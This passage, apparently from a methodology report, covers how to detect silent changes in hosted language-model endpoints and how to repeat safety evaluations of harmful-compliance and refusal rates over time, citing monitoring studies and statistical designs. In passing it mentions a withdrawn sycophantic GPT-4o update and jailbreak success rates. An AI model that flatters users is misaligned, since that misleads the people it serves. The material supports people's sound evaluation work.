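Answers can vary even on a machine with no other users. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on rented hardware, sending one request at a time, with and without caching. Caching lets a server reuse its calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. With caching off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten set-ups. With it on, a request that used stored results could get a different answer from one that did not. For one small model, caching altered 37% of multi-step tasks, and 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each. On a set of school maths problems, however,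 about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and accuracy did not detectably change. Such variation makes a harmful-compliance rate noisier but does not necessarily bias it.

### Comparing texts

A monitor therefore has to check whether the answers vary in a new way, and a single different answer proves nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard problem of comparing two samples. They collected short answers from an endpoint and from a reference copy of the model, and scored the similarity of each pair of answers position by position. The distance between the two sources is:

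average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

If two sources produce the same mixture of answers, the distance between them is zero apart from chance variation. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a Llama model was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

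Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and build a reference copy. Outsiders cannot do that with GPT or Claude, so they can only compare the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. The test can also miss subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) in smaller models less than 20% of the time. Differences in serving software could also cause false positives.

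### The log-probability test

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens. These numbers are much more informative than the tokens alone. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 50% to 48%, someone who saw only the tokens would need nearly 10,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. The log probability shows the fall almost directly, with only rounding noise added.

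Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider). Do this N times in each of two periods.
2. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
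3. Average each candidate's log probability over each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, then average those differences. This is the test statistic, S.
5. Pool all the replies, shuffle them into two random groups of N and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

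In an invented example, three candidates have average log probabilities of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 in the first period, and −0.46, −1.45 and −2.59 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and their average, S, is 0.10. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give an S at least that large, the p-value is 0.004. The shuffled groups contain the same rounding noise as the real ones, so they show how large S gets from noise alone.

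Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models to find out how small a change their test could detect. They trained some a little further, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The table compares their test with Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The score is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

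| Method | Score | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so the log-probability test's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price. It was also better at finding very small changes, reliably detecting the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights. The algebra questions needed a deletion of one in 16, and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a popular form of extra training that takes little computing power and alters a model far less than ordinary training does. The five models were small, with at most 8 billion weights each.

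### Tracking 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" to 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An ordinary significance test would be useless at this scale, because hourly tests with a 5% false positive rate would produce about 227 false alarms a day.

They used a much stricter rule. For each endpoint, they calculated S between one run of 24 hourly replies and the next, and tracked its recent average and standard deviation. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that average. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical candidate has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The study could therefore miss many changes that the same method would catch in the laboratory. It could also miss a large change that a provider introduced gradually over a couple of weeks, because each day would differ only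 slightly from the day before.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for a year, or the equivalent, such as three endpoints tracked for four months each.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
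| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But the rates differed too. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own models, had one change between them in 9.7 endpoint-years, while the other eight companies had 36 in 33.1. A company that hosts an open-weight model can compress it, move it to other chips or replace it with another model. Users might not expect such changes, since nobody can alter the published files.

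OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no flagged changes. At the average rate they would have had about six, so they seem to have been steadier than most. But a true rate of up to about 0.4 large changes per endpoint-year could have produced none in 6.9 endpoint-years. The result also applies only to OpenAI's own service, since one of the flagged changes was to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

No provider confirmed any of this. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues had asked some of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

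The method also depends on providers continuing to return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter did so. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made one-token requests impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

### OpenAI's own identifiers

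Outsiders would hardly need statistics to detect changes if the identifier in the "system_fingerprint" field of OpenAI's responses worked as a version number for the whole served system. To judge whether it does, Ristea and Mavroudis first defined what evaluators need from an identifier.

In their definition, a reference is stable only relative to a context, such as a period of time, a country or a group of users. Every request under that name within the context must reach the same configuration, and the reference fails if the name leads to "more than one materially different configuration". Git, a system for tracking versions of code, has both stable and changing references. It calculates a commit's identifier from the commit's contents, so the identifier always refers to the same commit, while a branch name moves to newer code by design.

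Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety finding "bound" if it refers to the same system wherever and whenever people rely on it. An unbound finding may still be true of the tested system, but nobody can establish which system that was.

In a two-month survey of six OpenAI model names, researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints. They sent requests in sets of 100, about twice a day, at temperature zero and from a single account, so that any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

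| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

OpenAI (2023) expected the value to change "a few times a year" when it introduced the field. But many of the 223 fingerprints seen in two months were probably in use at the same time, so they are not evidence of 223 updates. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user's much earlier post on OpenAI's forum, reports two different fingerprints in only four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI presumably runs each model on many groups of machines with slightly different set-ups, and a request can go to any of them.

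An evaluator could still have used the fingerprint field to check which snapshot an alias was using, though not whether the system behind a snapshot had stayed the same. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 fingerprint values with the August 2024 snapshot, the version that OpenAI's documentation says the alias pointed to. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other name. This check is becoming unavailable, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

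Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field cannot serve as a stable reference, and the survey clearly supports this. But the survey does not show that the names do not meet their definition, because a new fingerprint does not necessarily mean a "materially different" configuration. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) says only that users "may see different outputs" when the fingerprint changes.

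### No changes or 129 fingerprints?

The two studies seem to contradict each other about the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Chauvin and colleagues flagged no change in it between June and December 2025, but Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 fingerprints for it in spring 2026.

Both results can be right. A new fingerprint might mark a change that doesn't affect the answers, such as a move to an identical machine. The periods don't overlap, so OpenAI may have changed its service in between. The rule for flagging a change was also so strict that dozens of small shifts could have gone undetected. And if a provider spreads requests over many set-ups at once, the differences between them become part of the endpoint's normal variation, which the rule is designed not to flag.

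The most likely explanation is that the snapshot did not undergo a large, abrupt change in late 2025, but the systems around it varied constantly. This is fairly reassuring for most evaluators, because constant variation affects both sides of a concurrent comparison. Researchers could easily check this explanation by recording the fingerprint and log probabilities for the same requests, but neither study reports both.

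### Detecting changes without log probabilities

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. Several of the same researchers have since developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the first token of each answer (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely first token of the answer.

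At a low temperature, a tie is extremely sensitive to small changes. When only two tokens are in contention, the probability of the first is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ temperature))

The gap is the difference between the raw scores the model gives the two tokens. In a perfect tie the gap is zero, and each token comes up half the time. Suppose an update moves the gap to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If the gap had initially been 1, the first token would have come up every time at this lower temperature, before and after the update, and the test would have found nothing. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any change if there is a tie, and shrinks to zero if there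 is not.

Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding creates them, and noise from batching changes which option comes out ahead in a near-tie from one run to the next. This monitor therefore benefits from variation that makes other monitors less effective.

B3IT first sends many very short prompts to an endpoint, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those whose first output token varies. It then samples each of these prompts, called border inputs, 50 times to set a baseline. At each later check, it takes three new samples from each of five border inputs and compares the mixture of tokens with the baseline. In tests on altered open-weight models, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. A version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature zero scored 0.88 at a cost of $67.

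A survey of 131 inexpensive endpoints found at least one border input on 78% of them. Some endpoints produced none in 6,000 requests, and two hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

For the field test, the team checked 53 endpoints, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, once a day for 23 days in early 2026. They counted a change only if the mixture of tokens stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then stayed far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. That is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the endpoints and rules were different, so it does not show that changes have become more frequent. The four-day condition also excludes brief changes, so an update as short-lived as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw after three days, would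 probably not have counted.

One of the eight changes is documented in the host's public change log. On 29 January, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. The change was not silent for anyone who read the log, but its detection shows that B3IT can find a real change. Two more of the eight affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other hosts, around the time Together replaced the same model with a newer version. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those hosts may have made the same swap, but they have no confirmation.

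### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that an endpoint's output has probably changed and roughly when, but it doesn't identify the cause, which can be almost anything. With hourly or daily checks, the estimated date is usually accurate to within a day or two, which is close enough for an evaluator to split a long test into periods before and after the change.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a third monitor, which compares the meaning of short answers over time. In trials on their own server, it detected a new model, new serving software or quantization at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model hosted by the company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model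 to another hardware provider, so the alarm was correct even though the model itself had not changed. In the log-probability study, the tokens from one Chutes endpoint changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software labels tokens.

Some endpoints vary so often that a before-and-after comparison would have no stable baseline. When Leshin and colleagues tracked the model Kimi K2 across several hosts in November 2025, the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one at nearly every check.

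The size of a shift does not reliably show how much it matters. Gao and colleagues tested whether endpoints with larger differences in their text also had larger differences in accuracy on coding problems. They found a moderate link, with text distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. They did not examine refusals, and none of these monitoring studies measured the rate of harmful compliance before and after an alarm.

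The absence of an alarm is even harder to interpret because, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, a provider who recognised the monitoring requests could keep the answers to them constant while changing the rest. They suggest publishing some of the test prompts, so that other people can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret. Chauvin and colleagues think a provider who cheated this way would risk its reputation, and there is no evidence that any provider has done it.

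A more ordinary problem arises when a developer retunes a safety filter. If the filter blocks requests for phishing emails, retuning it may sharply reduce the harmful-compliance rate, but the model's reply to "x" will stay the same because the filter wouldn't block a single letter. The cheapest monitors are therefore likely to miss some of the changes that matter most to safety evaluators, who can detect them only by sending harmful requests again.

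## Safety tests repeated on the same model name

Few evaluators have sent the same harmful or sensitive requests to one model name on two or more dates and compared the answers. Their results often depend on how they scored the answers and how many they collected.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known repeated test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the paper's first version, and from 84.0% to 51.1% in a revised version.

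The two pairs of figures differ because the questions differed. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers, and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was checking for divisors, so a test made up only of primes made the March version look almost perfect and the June version look almost incapable. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of capability.

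The revised test added 500 composites, which answers part of the objection. A model that always gives the same answer would now score 50%. The June version scored barely more, at 51.1%, but the March version scored 84.0%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, so their composites may have been harder to identify than those in the revised test.

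Chen and colleagues ran several other tests on GPT-4:

| Test of GPT-4 | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that passed as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after clean-up | 52% | 70% |

The last two rows show how much a scoring rule can affect the results. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, so an automatic checker rejected them. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version scored higher on programming than the other version.

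The safety results are more reliable. The team labelled the answers to 100 sensitive questions by hand, and a fall from 21 answers to 5 would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. GPT-3.5's count rose from 2 to 8, but a rise that small could be chance. Both versions of GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question when given a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals.

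Chen and colleagues also checked how much answers vary when the model stays the same. They put the opinion-poll questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of check a null test and recommends running it routinely, because models' answers vary and AI judges make mistakes. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs of one safety benchmark on an unchanged model varied enough that a researcher might have drawn different conclusions depending on the run.

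OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots through its API at the same time, so these results are not evidence of a silent change. They do show how much a baseline can change between two versions released three months apart, and an evaluator who uses an alias risks that kind of change.

### A ten-week study

Wiese (2026) came closer to testing for silent changes in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, published in *PLOS One*. Wiese put the same 240 prompts to three hosted models every week for ten weeks. Three trained people scored the answers for correctness without knowing which model had written them. Wiese describes the models only by type in the article and lists their identifiers in a supplementary file. Model A is a closed model from a major company, Model B has openly available weights, and Model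 C handles both text and images.

Model A stayed stable and Model B improved steadily. Model C got worse in the middle of the study, and a statistical procedure that Wiese had chosen in advance found one change point, in week 6. In week 7, Model C's scores were 0.85 standard deviations lower, a large drop. Published weights do not improve by themselves, so Model B's host may have replaced the model or changed how it ran. More lenient scoring is a less likely explanation because it should have raised Model A's scores too, although those were already the highest.

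The safety results are much weaker than the correctness results. Forty of the 240 prompts were safety prompts, and the total of 7,200 answers means one answer per prompt per week. A single answer therefore changes the weekly safety rate by 2.5 percentage points. The table converts the published rates into numbers of answers.

| Model and week | Refusals | Out of 40 | Unsafe answers | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
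| Model C, week 4 | 5% | 2 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Model C, week 7 | 6% | 2.4 | 3% | 1.2 |
| Model C, week 10 | 5% | 2 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Model B, week 4 | 12% | 4.8 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Model B, week 10 | 6% | 2.4 | 1% | 0.4 |

Rounding could explain some of the rates, since 12% might be 12.5%, and 2% or 3% might be 2.5%. But five of the ten rates are 1% or 6%, and no multiple of 2.5 rounds to either value. Those five could be averages over several weeks. The phrase "mean toxicity probability" also appears in the table's caption, so the unsafe column may not be a count of answers, but that would not explain the refusals.

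Even at face value, the shifts in the safety measures are tiny. Wiese reports that these measures moved together with the drop in Model C's correctness, but the change from week 4 to week 7 was less than one extra refusal and less than one extra unsafe answer. Model B's refusals fell from about five to about two, which could easily be chance with 40 prompts. The study is decent evidence that one hosted model got worse at its tasks for a while, but it provides almost no evidence about whether any of the models became less safe.

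### One Gemini version over twelve days

In June 2026, the tester who compared two routes to a Gemini model on LessWrong found a larger shift after sending the same 100 harmful requests through the intermediary OpenRouter five times over twelve days. The model accepted 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19% of the requests, although the model name resolved to a single dated version, "gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219".

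Sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the overall fall. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points. If the true rate had stayed the same, five results this far apart would occur about once in 80 million tries. The first two runs provide a more direct measure of noise. Between them, 36 of the 100 decisions changed, 18 in each direction, which left the total at 57. If 36 decisions change direction at random, two totals will typically differ by about 6, whereas the first and last totals differ by 38.

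The tester also ran a null test, sending the requests twice over the same route in the same period. The model accepted 19 of 100 in one run and 16 of 83 in the other, where 17 requests failed, so both rates were about 19%.

A shift in traffic between routes could explain part of the fall in compliance. On 23 June the tester pinned each of two routes that OpenRouter offered for the model. Both reported the same dated version, but one accepted 27% of the requests and the other 2%. If OpenRouter had gradually moved traffic from the first route to the second, the overall rate would have fallen even if neither route had changed. Sending about two-thirds of requests to the first route would give the final 19%. But no mixture of the two routes can produce the earlier rates of 57% and 35%, so unless there was a third route, at least one of the two must have become less compliant before 23 June.

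The scoring may also have contributed. The automatic scorer counted an acceptance only if the answer contained a certain tag. Answers from one route almost always had the tag, while answers from the other were often plain prose without it. If traffic shifted to the second route, the measured acceptance rate would therefore have fallen more than the true rate. But the tester read the second route's untagged answers and found that 94% were explicit refusals, so the scorer could have missed at most about 6 percentage points of acceptance.

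With only one run per date, the series does not show when the rate fell or in how many steps. The 35% and 39% results are the same within the margin of error. OpenRouter may also have altered or rerouted the requests, so Google may not have changed anything.

Whatever the cause, an evaluator who tested this service without a safeguard on the first day and with one on the last could have credited a useless safeguard with a 38-point reduction. The dated version in the response would not have revealed the change.

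### Studies that found stability

Other repeated tests have found little change. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, asked six chatbots the same 90 questions about a lung disease every day from 4 to 10 December 2025. None of the chatbots changed significantly from day to day. On the 60 questions with a definite answer, ChatGPT got 54 to 58 right each day, and Gemini 3 got 51 to 56.

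This is only mildly reassuring. If chatbots change about as often as the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked by log probability, there was only about a one in ten chance that any of the six would undergo a large change in a given week. The daily tests were also too small for a fall from 57 correct answers on one day to 51 on the next to be statistically significant. And a developer could make a chatbot much more or less willing to answer dangerous questions without affecting what it says about inhalers.

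*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a similar check in which GPT-4.1 repeated a data-analysis task over five days. Its average results were fairly stable, though it responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for this kind of daily and weekly pattern in a much longer study, *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They gave one physics problem to a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 63% of the available marks, with no significant upward or downward trend. This agrees with the log-probability monitoring, which flagged no change in the same snapshot over a period that included those three months.

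Tschisgale and Wulff did find cycles. They split the series into regular waves of different lengths and found six that stood out from the noise, with periods from about nine hours to a week. Together, the cycles moved the average score by up to 14 percentage points between peak and trough. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute about 20% of the variation in average scores to these cycles, and suggest that providers may lower the quality of their service when their servers are busy.

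The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it appears from those figures. Judging by the spacing of the reported waves, the analysis covered about 87 frequencies, and a wave counted as significant if it passed a 95% threshold. If the threshold applied to each frequency separately, chance alone would produce about four such waves. There was also no peak at exactly 24 hours, where a daily rhythm would be easiest to see. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to differences in the daily rhythm between weekdays and weekends, which is possible. Even so, testing the control in the morning and the treatment at night would be an unnecessary risk.

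### Refusals and the 2024 election

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked refusals from July to September 2025. Every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model and later GPT-5 to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on topics such as abortion, policing and censorship. They used fixed versions of the pages, so edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results.

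Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no change, and GPT-5's rate did not rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that the company may have been responding to outside pressure over the war in Gaza. But each topic had only about ten pages, and the model answered once per page, so refusals rose from about two to about six. The increase could be due to chance, especially since the researchers looked for changes across more than 400 topics.

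They investigated a second case more thoroughly. In early September, refusals on abortion rose from none to two pages in ten for GPT-5, and then to three in ten for GPT-4.1. The team sent some of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it the other 12 times. It never refused the control, a page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular tests.

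That last result shows that a single answer can be misleading. If the model refuses a page 75% of the time, it still repeats it a quarter of the time, and the regular test then records the page as acceptable. The reruns came only after the rise, so they give a good estimate of the new refusal rates but not of the old ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion-related refusals probably increased. This seems reasonable if the model had repeated the pages in several earlier rounds, because it would repeat a page with a 75% refusal rate three times in a row less than 2% of the time.

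The team also changed its own procedure during the study. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave page length as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. From 15 August, the researchers shortened such pages and tried again, counting a refusal only if the model refused twice. This would have lowered the overall refusal rate even if the model had stayed the same, so it does not explain the later rise in refusals on Israel.

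The largest repeated study is Cen, Ilyas and colleagues' *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from that model's average answer to the same question.

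Answers changed abruptly on three dates. On 2 October only GPT-4o changed, because OpenAI had moved the alias from the May snapshot to the August one, which shows that the method can detect a real update. Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two changes, on 3 and 24 September. Most of the differences were small. When asked to predict the vote, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually began by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible, but after 3 September it tended to apologise first.

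The change on 3 September is suspicious because it affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights should not have changed. In a footnote, Cen and colleagues mention that they switched to a different version of a Perplexity model on the same date. If they also altered something that all the models shared, such as the software that sent the questions, that would explain why so many answers changed at once. They do not report such an alteration, so this is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as both companies silently updating their models on the same day.

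### When the grader changes

A change in the grader can look like a change in the model. Many safety studies have used Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a piece of text toxic. Google retrains it from time to time, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) found that Google appeared to have updated it without formally notifying users.

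Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore a well-known collection of about 99,000 short texts that it had already scored by 2020. The number of texts it rated toxic fell from 21,744 (about 22% of the collection) to 11,676 (about 12%). They describe this as a fall of 49%, but their counts imply 46%. If these same texts had been a model's answers to the same requests in two different years, an evaluator would have reported that the model had become much less toxic.

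The effect extended to published rankings. HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models, had stored toxicity scores for 37 models as each was added. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved answers with Perspective. The main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its answers had not changed.

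Researchers often sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups using the scores published in 2020, then score a model's answers with the current version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than scoring both prompts and answers with the current version. The likely reason is that the newer version is more lenient, so rescoring the prompts leaves only the worst ones in the toxic group, and those draw more toxic answers.

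Wiese's ten-week study depended on Perspective too. It counted an answer as unsafe if Perspective gave it a toxicity probability above 0.8, so Model C's brief rise in unsafe answers could have come from the grader. A person checked the automatic labels every week, which makes this less likely. Wiese also used GPT-4 Turbo to compare pairs of answers. He called it by an undated name, but reports that the version listed in the responses stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo's weekly agreement with the human raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for its preference for answers in a particular position raised the range to between 0.59 and 0.68.

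### Pooling studies of "GPT-4"

Researchers also mix versions when they combine other people's studies. A 2026 review of language models in mental health care pooled four studies of "GPT-4" and four of "GPT-3.5" to estimate how well each performed. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about the review, Zhang (2026) points out that the review's search covered November 2022 to March 2026. During that time, OpenAI released at least three dated snapshots of GPT-4 and then several of GPT-4o. Some studies identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which could mean any of several models. The pooled figure for GPT-4 may therefore describe "no single system a clinician could deploy".

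This is the same problem as the average of −4.5 points in the filter example, except that nobody can work out each version's share of the tests. The review did not record testing dates, and most of the original studies had not reported them. Zhang suggests using publication dates to rule out some versions, since a study published in September 2023 cannot have used a snapshot from that November. He also asks the reviewers to report each study's version and testing date where they can, and to check how the results change without the studies that name no version.

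The letter shows that the pooled estimates may mix results from different model versions, but not how much this affected the estimates. Zhang did not reanalyse the data, and the studies may have differed in other ways, such as the patients they included or the conditions they tested for.

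## What an evaluator can do without the developer's help

The reviewers in Zhang's letter were working from finished studies, so they could not control which version anyone had tested. An evaluator who is still planning a test can design it so that a silent update does less damage to the results. Most of the methods come from fields whose measurements also drift, such as physics, medicine and economics.

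### Running both conditions together

If the evaluator can turn a safeguard on and off with each request, the best protection is to send every test prompt with the safeguard on and with it off, back to back and in random order. This works if both conditions stay available and updates reach them at the same time. If the developer serves them from different machines and updates one group a day earlier, the evaluator is comparing two versions of the model for that day. Even with simultaneous updates, if an update changes the safeguard's effect, the result is an average over versions.

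Frequent switching matters more than the exact order. An evaluator might alternate batches without the filter (A) and with it (B) in the order A, B, A, B and so on, running k batches of each. If the model is updated just after an A batch, the updated model will run one more B batch than A batches. The error in the filter's estimated effect is then the change in the baseline divided by k. If the baseline falls by 6 points, the error is 3 points with two batches of each and 0.6 points with ten.

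Physicists use similar patterns. Swanson and Schlamminger (2010), in *Removal of zero-point drift from AB data and the statistical cost*, note that the order A, B, B, A cancels linear drift. They recommend simple alternation instead, removing the drift by calculation afterwards, and find that this loses almost no precision with more than 30 measurements. But they assume that drift follows a smooth curve, and a model update usually causes a sudden change.

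When a safeguard is set for a whole account and takes several minutes to come into force, the evaluator can use a switchback experiment, in which a coin toss decides the condition for each period of time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If half the drivers in a city get the new prices, they affect the other half's business, so the company switches the whole city back and forth between the old and new algorithms.

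The main danger is carryover, when one period's treatment affects the next period's results. This could happen with a hosted model if many successful attacks in one hour led the developer to flag the account. The service might then refuse more requests in the next hour, whichever condition was running. Bojinov and colleagues prove that, in the worst case they consider, assigning conditions by fair coin toss is best. If there is no carryover, the experimenter should toss at every period. If carryover lasts m periods, the tosses should be m periods apart, with the first and last stretches twice as long, and the analysis should use only periods after the effects of any earlier treatment have worn off.

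To test for an effect, the evaluator keeps the results as they are and has a computer repeat the coin tosses many times. The p-value is the share of these simulated schedules that give an effect at least as large as the real one. Four tosses allow only 16 schedules, so the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 16, or about 6%, even if the evaluator sends a million requests. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that such experiments often have many observations but few independent assignments.

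Switching more often therefore helps, unless carryover lasts a long time. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) recommends switching at every interval when errors in neighbouring periods are positively correlated, as they would be after an update that shifts all later results. An evaluator with several accounts can also run the safeguard on half of them, then swap the two halves. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops balanced designs of this kind, which improve precision while still guarding against carryover.

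### Measuring the baseline again

An evaluator who has measured the baseline and then the treatment can switch the safeguard off and measure the baseline again. Psychologists call this a reversal design. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* describes a programme to help people stop smoking that starts just as cigarette prices rise. If people smoke more again after the programme stops, while prices are still high, the price rise probably doesn't fully explain the earlier drop in smoking.

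In the invented filter example, the evaluator sends 1,000 requests in each of three evenly spaced runs. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

| Run | Harmful-compliance rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| March, without the filter | 20% | 17.5% to 22.5% |
| May, with the filter | 12% | 10.0% to 14.0% |
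| July, without the filter | 14% | 11.8% to 16.2% |

Compared with the July baseline, the rate was only 2 points lower with the filter, with an interval from 4.9 points lower to 0.9 points higher. The 8-point drop from March to May (4.8 to 11.2) would look like strong evidence for the filter on its own, but the July run shows that the baseline also fell, by 6 points (2.7 to 9.3).

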